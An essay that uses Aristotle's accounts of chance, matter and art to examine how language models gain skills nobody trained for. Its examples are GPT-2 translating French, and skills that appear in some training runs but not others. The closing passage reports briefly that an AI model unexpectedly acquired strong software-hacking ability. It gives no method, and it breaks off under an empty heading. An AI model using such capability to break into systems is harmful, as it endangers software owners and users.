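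An art supplies a form, and the same form can go into different pieces of matter. Aristotle says in Metaphysics Z.8 that Callias and Socrates have the same form and differ because their matter differs. So if two products of one art differ in a way the art does not account for, their matter is the natural place to look for the cause.

But a capacity to be otherwise explains only how an exception is possible. Knowing that bronze can either crack or stay whole does not explain why a particular statue cracked.

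In *Metaphysics* E.3, Aristotle imagines a man who will die by violence if he goes out, will go out if he is thirsty, and will be thirsty if he eats spicy food. The chain goes back to some starting point and no further. Aristotle ends the chapter by asking whether the starting point of a chance event is a cause in the sense of matter, purpose or mover. He says the question needs careful thought and leaves it open. In *Physics* II.6, however, he counts luck and spontaneity among the moving causes because, he says, some natural or intelligent agent is always at work.

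These passages are compatible if matter explains why exceptions can occur and a mover explains why a particular one did. Aristotle never says this, but his example in E.3 suggests it. He says that a living thing is bound to die because its body contains contraries, but whether it will die of disease or by violence is not yet settled. The man in the example is mortal because of his matter, but he leaves the house because he is thirsty. On this reading, saying that a model's ability "came from the data" may be true and still not explain why that particular ability arose, which is what an engineer most wants to know.

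### Bile and blue eyes

Matter also produces regular results. In *Parts of Animals* IV.2, Aristotle describes bile as a residue that serves no purpose. He says that animals sometimes make good use of residues, but that one should not look for a purpose in everything. Some things exist for an end, and many others follow from them by necessity. He notes that horses and deer have no gall bladder, and agrees with those who thought that animals live longer without bile. He was wrong about bile, which helps digest fat, but the passage is still the best evidence that he accepted regular results that serve no end, even though his argument in *Physics* II.8 seems to exclude them.

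Eye colour is a slightly different case. In *Generation of Animals* V.1, Aristotle says that an eye has a purpose but its blue colour does not. He explains the colour by the amount of fluid in the eye. A lot of fluid looks dark and a little looks blue, as deep and shallow water do. In *Aristotle's Philosophy of Biology*, Lennox (2001) draws a general rule from the chapter. A feature that neither belongs to the nature of a kind of animal nor is proper to each kind has no purpose, and an account of what the animal is should leave it out.

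Lennox also distinguishes conditional necessity from "preconditional" necessity, which does not depend on any end. An animal has certain materials in certain amounts whether or not an end requires them. A single feature, such as horns, can involve both kinds of necessity. Aristotle thinks that large animals have a surplus of earthy material, that in some of them it goes into horns, and that horned animals therefore have no upper front teeth. The horns are useful, but the surplus was there anyway, so a feature's usefulness does not show that its material was there for that use.

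Aristotle therefore uses matter to explain two different things. In E.2 it explains exceptions, because it could have been otherwise. In the cases of bile and blue eyes, it explains regular results through the properties it actually has. Engineers who trace an ability to the training data could mean either kind of explanation. If every model trained on similar data acquires the ability, the data are like the fluid in the eye. If only one model in twenty does, the data only made the ability possible, and something else must explain why that model differs from the rest.

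### Animals that arise from mud

Aristotle believed that shellfish and some insects have no parents. In *On the Generation of Animals*, he says that earth contains water, that water contains *pneuma*, a kind of warm air, and that all *pneuma* contains the heat that makes things alive. When this heat becomes enclosed, an animal quickly takes shape. *Metaphysics* Z.9 compares these animals to the patient who recovers without a doctor, because their matter can give itself the motion that seed gives in other animals.

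Spontaneous generation is a problem because it happens regularly. *Automaton and Spontaneous Generation* (Soardi, 2015) stresses that entire kinds of animal arise this way under the right conditions. The word for their spontaneous origin is related to *automaton*, but in the *Physics* nothing regular counts as *automaton*. *Recent Work on Aristotelian Biology* (Grene, 2000) notes that both Lennox and the historian G. E. R. Lloyd take up the problem.

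Lennox distinguishes chance processes by their lack of guidance, not by how often they produce a result. A craftsman's tools are guided by his craft, which is the form of the product. Chance processes can also have beneficial results, but they are not directed at them. By this standard, a shellfish is spontaneous because no parent's form guides the heat in the mud, however many shellfish the mud produces. Stavrianeas (2008), in *Spontaneous Generation in Aristotle's Biology*, offers a related reason. When animals with parents reproduce, the process is directed at repeating the same form in each generation. When outside heat happens to meet suitable material, nothing directs the process at repeating a form, even if the results follow a pattern.

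One objection is that this keeps the word "spontaneous" by giving up the test of regularity, the first of the five questions. A defender could answer that heat and suitable mud meet by coincidence, and that only what follows is regular. Similarly, creditors are regularly paid when they run into a willing debtor, but not when they go to the market. Panayides (2013), in *Aristotle on chance and spontaneous generation. A discussion note*, also considers the conflict merely apparent. The defence is weaker if the mud warms up every summer, because then the meeting is regular too.

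Soardi prefers to say that Aristotle had noticed a natural mechanism, resting on material necessity, that chance does not adequately describe. That seems the better account of the regularity, though a shellfish, unlike bile, has organs that do things for it, and Stavrianeas allows that one can explain these by their functions. Order alone does not settle the issue. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle (translated by Coughlin, 2019), observes that grubs and gnats come to be in an orderly way without any Platonic Idea as their model, and that periodic illnesses are orderly too.

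Menn explains that Aristotle allowed spontaneous generation only in "bloodless" animals, roughly the invertebrates, and thought that a process like heating could no more produce a horse than a house. Most earlier thinkers held that the world had a beginning, so they had to suppose a first horse with no parents. Aristotle had to say that there never was a first horse, and that the world and its kinds of blooded animals have always existed.

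Shellfish that seemed to form from mud by themselves do in fact have parents. Oysters, for example, release eggs and sperm into the water, and the larvae are too small to see without a microscope. When models regularly show an ability that nobody trained them to have, engineers have a similar reason to search the training data for examples of it before concluding that the network developed it on its own.

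### What self-moving matter would mean for a network

Under Z.9, matter can count as self-moving even if something outside it has to start the change, as long as that outside mover need not have the art. A patient who needs the sun to recover can therefore qualify. A file of weights on a disk also does nothing by itself, so a network's matter would count as self-moving towards some ability only if ordinary training could start the process without anyone knowing how to produce that ability.

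An instrument adds no knowledge to that of the person using it. If the trainers do not know how to produce the ability, their training loop lacks that art too, just as the sun lacks the art of medicine. This holds even though the loop is the trainers' own instrument and adjusts the weights at every step, much as a builder places every stone.

The later steps would also have to come mainly from the network and the data. The trainers choose the step size and the formula for the loss, but the slope of the loss, which guides each adjustment, also depends on the current weights and the batch of text. If the matter is self-moving, the weights and the text should lead to the ability under many reasonable choices of step size and loss. Engineers could check this by training on the same data with different methods. If the ability appeared only under one peculiar loss formula, that formula would have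 shaped it, and the network would be more like the stones.

Aristotle's description of an embryo illustrates such a process. In a passage that Soardi quotes, Aristotle says that the parts of the animal are potentially present in the matter, and that once something starts the movement, they follow one after another, as in automatic puppets. A network would resemble the embryo if learning one skill made the next easier, without the trainers having arranged the order.

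Finally, some active part of the ability would have to be present before training. It might be in the data, as passages of text that already display the skill. If the data are a mould and not matter, it would have to be in the network. That is hard to believe when the starting weights are random, but easier to believe for fine-tuning, where the matter is a model that has already learned a great deal. A few hundred examples might then act like the doctor's rubbing and set off a change much larger than anything they contain.

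Z.9 makes this last condition a little easier to meet. Aristotle says that an animal can come only from another actual animal, but a quality only needs to exist potentially beforehand. An ability is a quality of a model, so no earlier model needs to have had it. But "potentially" has to mean more than that suitable training could have given the network the ability, since a suitable builder can also turn stones into a house. The network would have to be about as close to having the ability as a body that lacks only warmth is to being healthy.

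## Translation learned from text collected as English

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to predict text from the web. They had removed non-English pages from that text, yet the model could translate some French. The case can be compared to Aristotle's example of a patient who recovers without a doctor, because later researchers traced much of this kind of ability to translations already in the training data.

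### What GPT-2 could do

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes WebText, a dataset built from pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. It contained about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, or one part in 4,000. Earlier projects that taught machines to translate without translated examples had commonly used about 500 times as much French.

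To test the model, the researchers gave it several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and a French version, and then a new English sentence with an equals sign after it. They took the first sentence that the model produced as its translation. The usual score for translation, BLEU, measures how far a machine's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

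Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is too short. A system whose full-length output had shares of 40%, 15%, 6% and 3% would score about 10.

GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, better than several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples, but the best such system scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attributed the better score to GPT-2's strong command of English, which they had trained it for. So the unplanned part of the ability was mostly a little knowledge of French.

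They write that the result surprised them because they had filtered out the non-English pages. But earlier in the paper they speculate that a large enough model will learn whatever tasks its text demonstrates, since this helps it to predict the text, and they give translating English into French as one example. They also print some stray translations from WebText. In one, a man says that he is not the cleverest man in the world and adds, in French, that he is not a fool.

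Text collections filtered to keep only English normally still contain some foreign text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) examined several supposedly English collections, including a public imitation of WebText, and found foreign text in all of them. Some of it appeared with translations, such as the Japanese word for "college" next to the English one. They think it is probably impossible to remove all the foreign text from a large web collection, because language detectors make mistakes and nobody can check that much text by hand.

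### Accidental translations in PaLM's data

Google's PaLM, a much larger model with 540 billion weights, also translated well although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched its training data for translations that were there by accident. They first used a program that labels the language of each token to find passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of the passages in the data. They read 100 of the English-French passages and found that more than half had nothing to do with translation. In these, people had switched languages in conversation, writers had cited a French book, or a web page happened to contain two unrelated texts.

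The researchers therefore looked next for translations in particular. They used another program to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close enough. They found over 30 million translation pairs, covering all 44 languages, in only 0.34% of all passages. To check the quality of the pairs, they trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million French-English ones. It scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

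They then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, replacing those passages with other bilingual text. They tested the models on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the request. Without the translations, the average score fell from 12.5 to 5.1 for a model with 1 billion weights, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 for one with 8 billion. The larger model still scored 17.3 when the researchers removed all the foreign text they could detect. They suggest that larger models make better use of the foreign text that detectors miss, and of similarities between languages that share an alphabet.

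Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment. Their models had 1.35 billion weights and learned from equal amounts of English and one other language. For English and French, 2.4% of the documents contained both languages, and about 15% of those were translations, such as thesis abstracts, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings. Most of the others merely mixed the two languages. The researchers removed all the bilingual documents and then put back one kind at a time, with these results in BLEU:

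| Training text | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| No bilingual documents | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Only translations put back | 22.7 | 28.8 |
| Only mixed-language documents put back | 17.4 | 18.7 |

Without bilingual documents, the model for German often did not answer in German, and when it did, its translations left out details. Translations made up well under 1% of the text, but adding them back restored nearly all of the lost ability. Other skills that involve two languages, such as answering a question in one language about a text in another, changed much less.

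### Answers to the five questions

Translation seems to follow for the most part from this kind of training, at least in large enough models. Briakou and colleagues found that the more text PaLM's data contained in a language, the more translations it contained, with a correlation of 0.94. Even the English filter's failure was regular, if Blevins and Zettlemoyer are right. The ability surprised GPT-2's makers, but an outcome can be regular before anyone notices. This regularity counts against calling the ability luck.

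People could certainly aim to make a machine translate, since engineers had been building translation systems for decades. It is less clear whether GPT-2's makers aimed at this. They hoped that the model would learn many tasks from varied text, and they tested it on translation. But they had not arranged for it to learn French, and their filter made this harder by removing non-English webpages. Such a broad hope, like the wish for a generally capable model, does not make each resulting ability a product of their art.

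"OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web text" is too general to be the proper cause of its ability to translate. The test proposed earlier for the model that identifies judges, removing a suspected cause and retraining, points here to translations in the training data. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) narrow the cause further. They trained two models on the same sentences in English, Indonesian and Chinese. In one model's data, each sentence stood next to its translation. In the other's, they shuffled the English sentences. With no examples in the request, the first model scored 22.0 from English into Indonesian and the second scored 2.0. So the cause is having the two versions side by side, not just having both somewhere in the data. None of these experiments used GPT-2, so in its case this explanation is an inference, though a good one.

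The cause of GPT-2's ability to translate is internal only if the training data count as its matter. In that case, the ability is best classed as a by-product of matter rather than a conditionally necessary means of predicting WebText. A perfect predictor would have to predict the translations in WebText too, but GPT-2 was far from perfect, and the data contained so little French that it could have predicted the text almost as well without learning any.

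### Whether part of the ability was already there

Aristotle says that health can come about without art because part of it is already present in a body that can move itself in the right way. A translation in the data could be such a part. It is only an instance of the skill, but it can start a process that leads to the skill, as warmth can start a recovery. Experiments by Shao and colleagues support this reading, since taking out the translations removed much of the ability and putting them back restored it. Qorib and colleagues also found that models trained to translate in one direction could not translate in the other, so it seems that the part has to belong to the same ability that the model acquires.

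*Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that training does not simply copy the ability to translate from the text into the weights. The researchers trained a model on nine languages without deliberately adding translations, saved 200 copies of it during training, and tested how well each copy translated single words. At first the model mostly repeated words from the request, which works only when two languages happen to share a word. Later it began to translate words that had nothing in common with their translations. The researchers also counted how often each word and its translation had appeared, separately and close together. These counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a word correctly.

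This fits Aristotle's account better than copying would. Warmth alone does not complete a recovery either, because the body has to do the rest. Körner and colleagues put layers from the finished model into copies saved earlier in training. They found that about halfway through training, the copies' middle layers could already support most of the final performance, although the unaltered copies could not yet translate nearly as well. The model also learned to copy before it learned to translate, which resembles Aristotle's embryo, whose parts develop one after another once something starts the movement.

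It is less certain that the matter moved itself. Several teams got translation from accidental examples with different data and model sizes, and none of them had to steer each step. But they all trained their models to predict the next token, so their results do not show whether models would also learn to translate with a very different loss. Shao and colleagues' models retained some ability to translate even when trained without bilingual documents. If imperfect filtering does not explain this, the relevant "part" includes more than translations, perhaps similarities in how people use different languages to talk about the same things.

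### The people who wrote the text

One can object that a translation on a web page, unlike warmth in a body, is a product of art, because somebody who knew both languages wrote it. On this view, GPT-2's ability to translate came from the art of thousands of bilingual writers, not from matter. Radford and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they thank everyone who wrote the text in WebText.

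*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws a distinction that supports the objection. A quartz crystal can turn pressure into voltage because of how simple atoms interact, without anyone having designed it to. Language models, by contrast, get their abilities by extracting facts and rules from inputs that already have a complex structure. If that is right, tracing a model's ability to translate to its training data leads back to the people who wrote that data.

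Aristotle's notion of matter can partly resolve this objection. Bricks are the brickmaker's product and the builder's matter, so the data can likewise be the trainers' matter even though writers made them. But a translated sentence is already a complete piece of translation, while a brick does not resemble a house, so the writers' art is much closer to the model's ability than the brickmaker's art is to the house.

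GPT-2 is perhaps more like a patient who gets well by following advice that a doctor wrote for somebody else. No doctor treated this patient, but it would be odd to call the recovery spontaneous, because medicine guided it. Most of the writers whose translations ended up in WebText wanted only to help a reader understand a particular sentence. Others wanted to teach. One passage explains a French question word by word, and dictionary writers mean to help other people translate. They wanted human readers to gain much the same ability that GPT-2 gained.

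This does not make the ability a product of art in the full sense, because no writer aimed to produce a model that could translate. *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, a chapter of a book on artefacts, distinguishes what art causes from artefacts proper, so art may cause things that are not artefacts. GPT-2's French could be one of these, since it owes something to the art of translation but no translator set out to make it. The objection shows that "by-product of matter" is an incomplete explanation, but it does not give the trainers any more credit, since the art was not theirs.

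### If the data are a mould

If the data are treated as a mould instead of matter, the only matter is the untrained network. Its random starting weights contain no French, so the comparison with the patient fails. The source of the ability is then outside the network, so "by-product of matter" no longer describes it correctly. Luck does not describe it well either, because the result is regular.

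The trainers chose the training text, which brings the ability closer to their art, but they chose it for its English and tried to filter out the French. The French that remained was like a mark that a sculptor had tried to smooth out of a mould but that still showed up in the bronze. This was a failure of the filter rather than the model, since knowing some French doesn't make an English model worse at English. The ability is therefore an incidental effect of the trainers' art, and the art of the people who wrote the translations still explains it best.

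### Translations included on purpose

Developers no longer have to rely on accident to get a model that translates. *HPLT 3.0 (2025)*, a large public collection of text, includes documents that its makers matched with their translations, in 406 pairs of languages. Aristotle says in *Physics* II.2 that in the products of art we make the material with a view to its function, whereas in natural things the material is already there. Developers who add such documents so that a model will translate are making their material in this sense. Translation is then no longer incidental, and if the developers know how to produce it reliably, it is a product of their art.

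That knowledge involves more than having the right text. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on English documents and machine translations of them into French, arranged in different ways. After equal amounts of training, a model that always saw the documents separately scored 19.25 BLEU, and one that always saw each document next to its translation scored 14.23. A model that began with paired documents and finished with separate ones scored 34.03. The researchers also restarted that model's schedule of step sizes when they switched it to separate documents, so the arrangement may not explain the whole gain. But a model with the same restart and the opposite order scored only 22.34. All of these models learned from the same collection of text and differed in its arrangement and the training schedule, both of which the trainers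 chose.

In an intermediate case, a developer today may train on ordinary web text, know that it contains translations, and leave them in without caring whether the model learns to translate. This developer foresees the ability but does not aim at it, so it is still a by-product, like the sawdust a carpenter knows sawing will make. The ability would be a product of the developer's art only if the developer kept the translations in order to produce it.

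## Skills that appear in some training runs and not in others

Translation appeared repeatedly in models whose training data contained enough translated text. Other skills are less dependable. Engineers can train two networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed, and find that only one has a particular skill. The trainers knew the same things both times, so such skills look more like luck than any of GPT-2's do.

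### Hundreds of runs of the same small model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two tasks. In one, the model received two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. In the other, it had to add two long numbers, writing the answer backwards with markers to show which digits belonged together. The training data contained counts of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits, while the tests used counts of 60 numbers and sums of 40 digits. For each size of network, they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, each with a different seed.

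The researchers made the networks larger by adding layers or by adding attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the network uses to predict the next one. The smallest networks all failed at the longer sums. With two heads per layer instead of one, or three layers instead of two, a separate group of successful models appeared. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one at very low accuracy and one at very high. The share of successful runs, which the researchers defined as those with more than 20% accuracy, rose gradually with size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a single size, because successes began to outnumber failures there.

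In the counting exercise, networks with one layer counted 30 numbers almost perfectly whatever the seed, but none could count 60. With two layers, about a quarter of the runs failed. As the researchers widened the network, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again, even though the successful models kept improving.

Large models are expensive, so researchers usually train only one of each size, and their results depend on the random seed. Among the 250 seeds for counting, seed 93 gave the most sudden improvement as model size increased, and seed 205 gave the steadiest.

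Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in two existing language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the last layers with random weights and continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, with 20 runs for each mixture. The resulting models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell into separate groups.

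The 2026 version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, adds an experiment on grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which produces an ungrammatical question here. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The data also contained statements for the model to repeat, some of which encouraged the English rule and some the cruder one. When 90% of these statements encouraged the English rule, most six-layer networks got every test question right, and some got every one wrong. Three-layer networks followed neither rule consistently and mostly scored around 70%. A summary for general readers concludes that an AI's abilities depend heavily on luck.

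In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They examined Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes. One task was to complete a string of characters that had already appeared once. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

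The researchers then compared the last saved copy that failed with the first that succeeded. Between these two copies, some attention heads had stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and begun to focus on particular tokens. One head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model needed to copy. When the researchers put the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier copy, that copy recovered most of the skill. These patterns are a much better candidate for the proper cause than the seed, though they don't explain why they developed in one run and not in another.

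The variation also occurs in larger networks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, whose benchmark scores differed widely between seeds. The differences remained substantial when the data came in the same order every time and only the starting weights changed. Some skills, however, appear consistently across runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports on attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. With three seeds for each of six training set-ups, these heads appeared at nearly the same point each time.

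### Whether the jumps are real

These experiments are relevant to an older dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models cannot predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among these abilities. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

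Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the choice of score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument: if a quantity rises steadily with size and a test records only whether it exceeds a pass mark, the test shows a sudden change. Scores that require a whole answer to be right have a similar effect. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, then

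probability that all k digits are right = pᵏ

If a model has the same probability p of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right 0.1% of the time when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, and 90% when p is 0.99. The model may therefore have improved steadily at single digits even if its score on whole answers rose suddenly.

Zhao and colleagues accept that scores can mislead in this way, so they also used a measure without a pass mark. They took the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token in each answer, then averaged these across answers, and still found the two clusters. On their account, Wei and colleagues were right that individual models can differ sharply, but size mostly changes the probability of success, and usually does so gradually.

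Other recent work finds jumps that the choice of score cannot explain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which of the rest reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. But much of this evidence concerns jumps during a single training run, while Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. A skill could appear suddenly in each run that acquires it, even if the share of runs that acquire it rises only gradually with model size.

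Krakauer and colleagues separate three claims that people make with the word "emergence". The first is that a skill improves sharply with a model's size, the second is that a model has a skill nobody specifically trained it for, and the third is that a model has formed an internal picture of some part of the world, such as the state of the board in a network trained only on legal Othello moves. Only the second claim bears directly on whether a skill belongs to the trainers' art. How sharply a skill improves doesn't show whether trainers intended it, because a skill they deliberately teach can improve suddenly and one nobody wanted can improve gradually.

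Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network reorganises so that a simpler description of its workings predicts what it does. They point out that a computer program may work only once its last part is in place, which produces a jump without emergence. The repetition task in Pythia looks like this, because it needs both the head that attends to the previous token and the head that copies.

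### Three readings of "for the most part"

Whether any of these skills is lucky in Aristotle's sense depends partly on whether it comes about "always or for the most part". On the simplest reading, something happens for the most part if it happens more often than not. *Physics Book II, Chapter 5 196b10-33*, a commentary on the passage, notes that Aristotle says some things happen always, some for the most part, and others by chance, but never says that these classes cover everything. Some things may therefore be irregular without happening by chance. Appearing in half of all runs is not enough to make a skill a matter of chance. The skill must also be something that a person could aim at, and it must have come about incidentally.

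Lindsay Judson has written at length on this link between chance and irregularity, beginning with the thesis *Aristotle on Necessity, Chance and Explanation* (1986). On the reading associated with Judson, a result is irregular if it seldom follows from a given kind of cause, even if it is common overall. People collect debts every day, but going to the market for some other reason seldom gets a debt paid. This reading fits the *Physics* well, since Aristotle considers how often the man went to the market to collect payments rather than how common payment is.

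A third reading takes "for the most part" to mark what is natural. In *The Machines of Daedalus*, Hull (2022) argues that a statement is true for the most part if it correctly describes how a thing's capacities are realised under given conditions, even if what it describes is rare. In Hull's example, wealth is beneficial for the most part, although few people are wealthy, because it gives people the means to use their political and rational capacities. Similarly, acorns grow into oaks for the most part, even if animals eat nearly all of them.

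This reading is harder to apply to a network. In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle says that natural things have a source of change within themselves, which beds and coats lack insofar as they are artifacts. We can say that something got in the acorn's way because we know what an acorn grows into when nothing does. The only such standard for a network is what its makers want. If we say that every small network is capable of long sums and that bad starting weights get in the way, we could equally say that every network is capable of failing at them and that good starting weights get in the way.

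### An invented example with 200 runs

Suppose a laboratory trains 100 small models and 100 large ones on the same text. A skill that nobody aimed for but some people would want appears in 30 of the small models and 95 of the large ones. Suppose too that repeating any run with the same seed gives an identical result. How regularly the skill appears then depends on how we describe what the laboratory did.

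| Description | How often the skill appears |
|---|---|
| Training a small model | 30 times in 100 |
| Training a large model | 95 times in 100 |
| Training a model of either size | 125 times in 200 |
| Training a small model with seed 17, one of the 30 | Every time |

The skill is a piece of luck when it results from training a small model, but training a large model produces it regularly, so in that case it is better classed as a by-product of matter. The five large models without the skill are the exceptions, and if the skill is dangerous, the laboratory was lucky to get those five.

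The third row shows why a bare count is not enough. The skill appeared in 62.5% of all the models, so it counts as regular because it appeared more often than not. If the laboratory had trained 900 small models and 100 large ones, and the rate for each size had stayed the same, the skill would have appeared in 365 out of 1,000 and counted as irregular. The mix of sizes would have changed the classification, although no model had acquired the skill any differently. Judson's reading avoids this problem because it depends on the kind of cause involved.

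A skill that appears in only some runs can still be a matter of luck, even though, as in the last row, the outcome of each run is certain once somebody has fixed the seed. The man in the market was also certain to be paid, given that he went on the right day and at the right hour, while a willing debtor was there with the money. Aristotle still calls the payment luck because he considers what the man chose to do, and the man chose only to go to the market. Similarly, the laboratory chose to train a small model on certain text. It picked the seed blindly, so the seed does not belong in the description of its choice.

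A seed is also a poor candidate for a kind of cause. It is a label that a program turns into starting weights, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the weights a seed produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can have as much effect as choosing all the weights afresh. "Seed 17" is therefore too specific to explain anything, as was the exact list of training files in the case of the court judgments.

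Once the engineers know that seed 17 produces the skill and reuse it for that purpose, the result is no longer luck, just as finding treasure is not luck for a gardener who plants a rosebush where he knows it is buried. They still do not know why the seed works, so by Aristotle's strict standard they have experience and not art. They would come closer to art if they found a feature of the starting weights that the 30 successful models shared and learned to produce it. Baherwani and colleagues did something comparable on an artificial task by pushing the attention heads towards the pattern that the task required. A network that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000.

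Engineers who want the skill in a small model can get it without understanding it, by training ten models and keeping one that has it. If each run has a 30% chance of producing the skill, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Each success is still lucky as a result of its own run, but the procedure as a whole works for the most part.

### Empedocles and the parts that happened to fit

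Empedocles, a philosopher who lived about a century before Aristotle, explained living things by a similar combination of chance and selection. He held that most parts of animals came to be by chance. Aristotle complains that Empedocles relied on chance without listing it among his causes. Empedocles wrote of the air, for example, that "it happened to run that way at that time, but it often ran otherwise". Training with different seeds could be described the same way.

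In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle presents the theory as a challenge to his own view that nature acts for ends. Rain does not fall to make the wheat grow, since the same rain can rot it, and perhaps teeth are no different. As Giardina explains the challenge, front teeth come up sharp and back teeth flat by necessity, and they suit tearing and chewing only by chance. Animals whose parts happened to fit together as if by design survived, and the rest, such as cattle with human faces, perished.

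Aristotle replies that teeth regularly come up where they are useful, so they cannot be coincidences and must be for an end. This argument from regularity is good against anyone who thinks that each new calf's teeth fit by a separate coincidence, but much weaker against someone who says that the coincidence happened long ago and calves have inherited the result ever since. Aristotle's account of the theory does not mention inheritance, but if we add it, chance can explain how a useful arrangement began, while inheritance and survival explain why it is now regular.

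The ten small models are a non-biological example of this. The engineers reliably end up with a skilled model, although no step in any of the runs was directed at the skill. Aristotle could fairly reply that the engineers aimed at the skill when they chose a model, whereas nobody does the choosing in Empedocles' account.

### Skills that the training score keeps

Nobody chooses which skills a model learns within a single training run, but a skill that helps lower the loss tends to stay. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a Pythia model had learned one of their tasks, it did not go back to giving a wrong answer. Training differs from the process Empedocles imagined because the training program calculates each adjustment instead of trying random changes and discarding the failures.

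A skill that is there because it lowers the loss is hard to call a chance result. By Aristotle's account, a chance result does not come about for the sake of what it achieves, and here what the skill achieves explains why it stayed. This holds even though no person wanted the skill. Suppose a farmer sieves grain to remove everything larger than a certain size, and some small weed seeds fall through with the wheat. The farmer did not want them, but it is no coincidence that they got through, because the sieve lets through whatever is small, and the only incidental fact is that some of the small things are weed seeds.

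Similarly, the trainers want a low loss and use the program to get it. The skill contributes to an end that they set when it is described as "something that helps to predict this text", but it may be incidental when described as "something that a burglar could use". If no network of that kind could reach such a low loss without the skill, the skill is a conditionally necessary means. Otherwise, if it appears regularly, it is better classed as a by-product of matter.

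Chance can still affect which skills a model acquires. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity for every skill that its data encourage, so the skills compete, and the starting weights and the order of the data influence which ones the network learns. A large network may have room for them all. If this is right, the score explains why a small model keeps a skill it has acquired, but the model may have acquired that skill rather than another by chance. The larger Pythia models all learned to complete the repeated string, and chance affected only how soon they did.

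The score cannot explain the main results of Zhao and colleagues in this way. No training example contained a count of 60 numbers, so counting that far could not lower the loss. In the grammar experiment, both rules gave the right answer to every training question. The training losses of the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, while their results on the new questions split into two groups. The plain sentences in the data affected how many runs learned the English rule, but they do not explain why only some runs trained on the same sentences learned it.

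In these cases the score rewards something else and the skill happens to come with it, just as a confectioner's sweets, made to taste pleasant, may also be wholesome. So if a developer trains one medium-sized model on short sums, expecting nothing more, and finds that it can also do long ones, the result is best described as luck. The case of Zhao and colleagues is slightly different because they were looking for this skill. They wrote the digits backwards and added markers because earlier researchers had found that both help with longer sums. These techniques made success more likely, but which of their 200 models succeeded was still a matter of luck.

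## Hacking skill that came with skill at programming

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was far better than earlier models at breaking into software. Anthropic said it had not set out to teach the model this skill. The ability to do long sums, discussed in the last section, appeared in only some small networks, but the hacking skill came with skill at programming, which the trainers wanted, and other companies' models have it too. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation here, and the more important question is whether someone who aims at one ability also aims at whatever regularly comes with it.

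### What Anthropic said about its model

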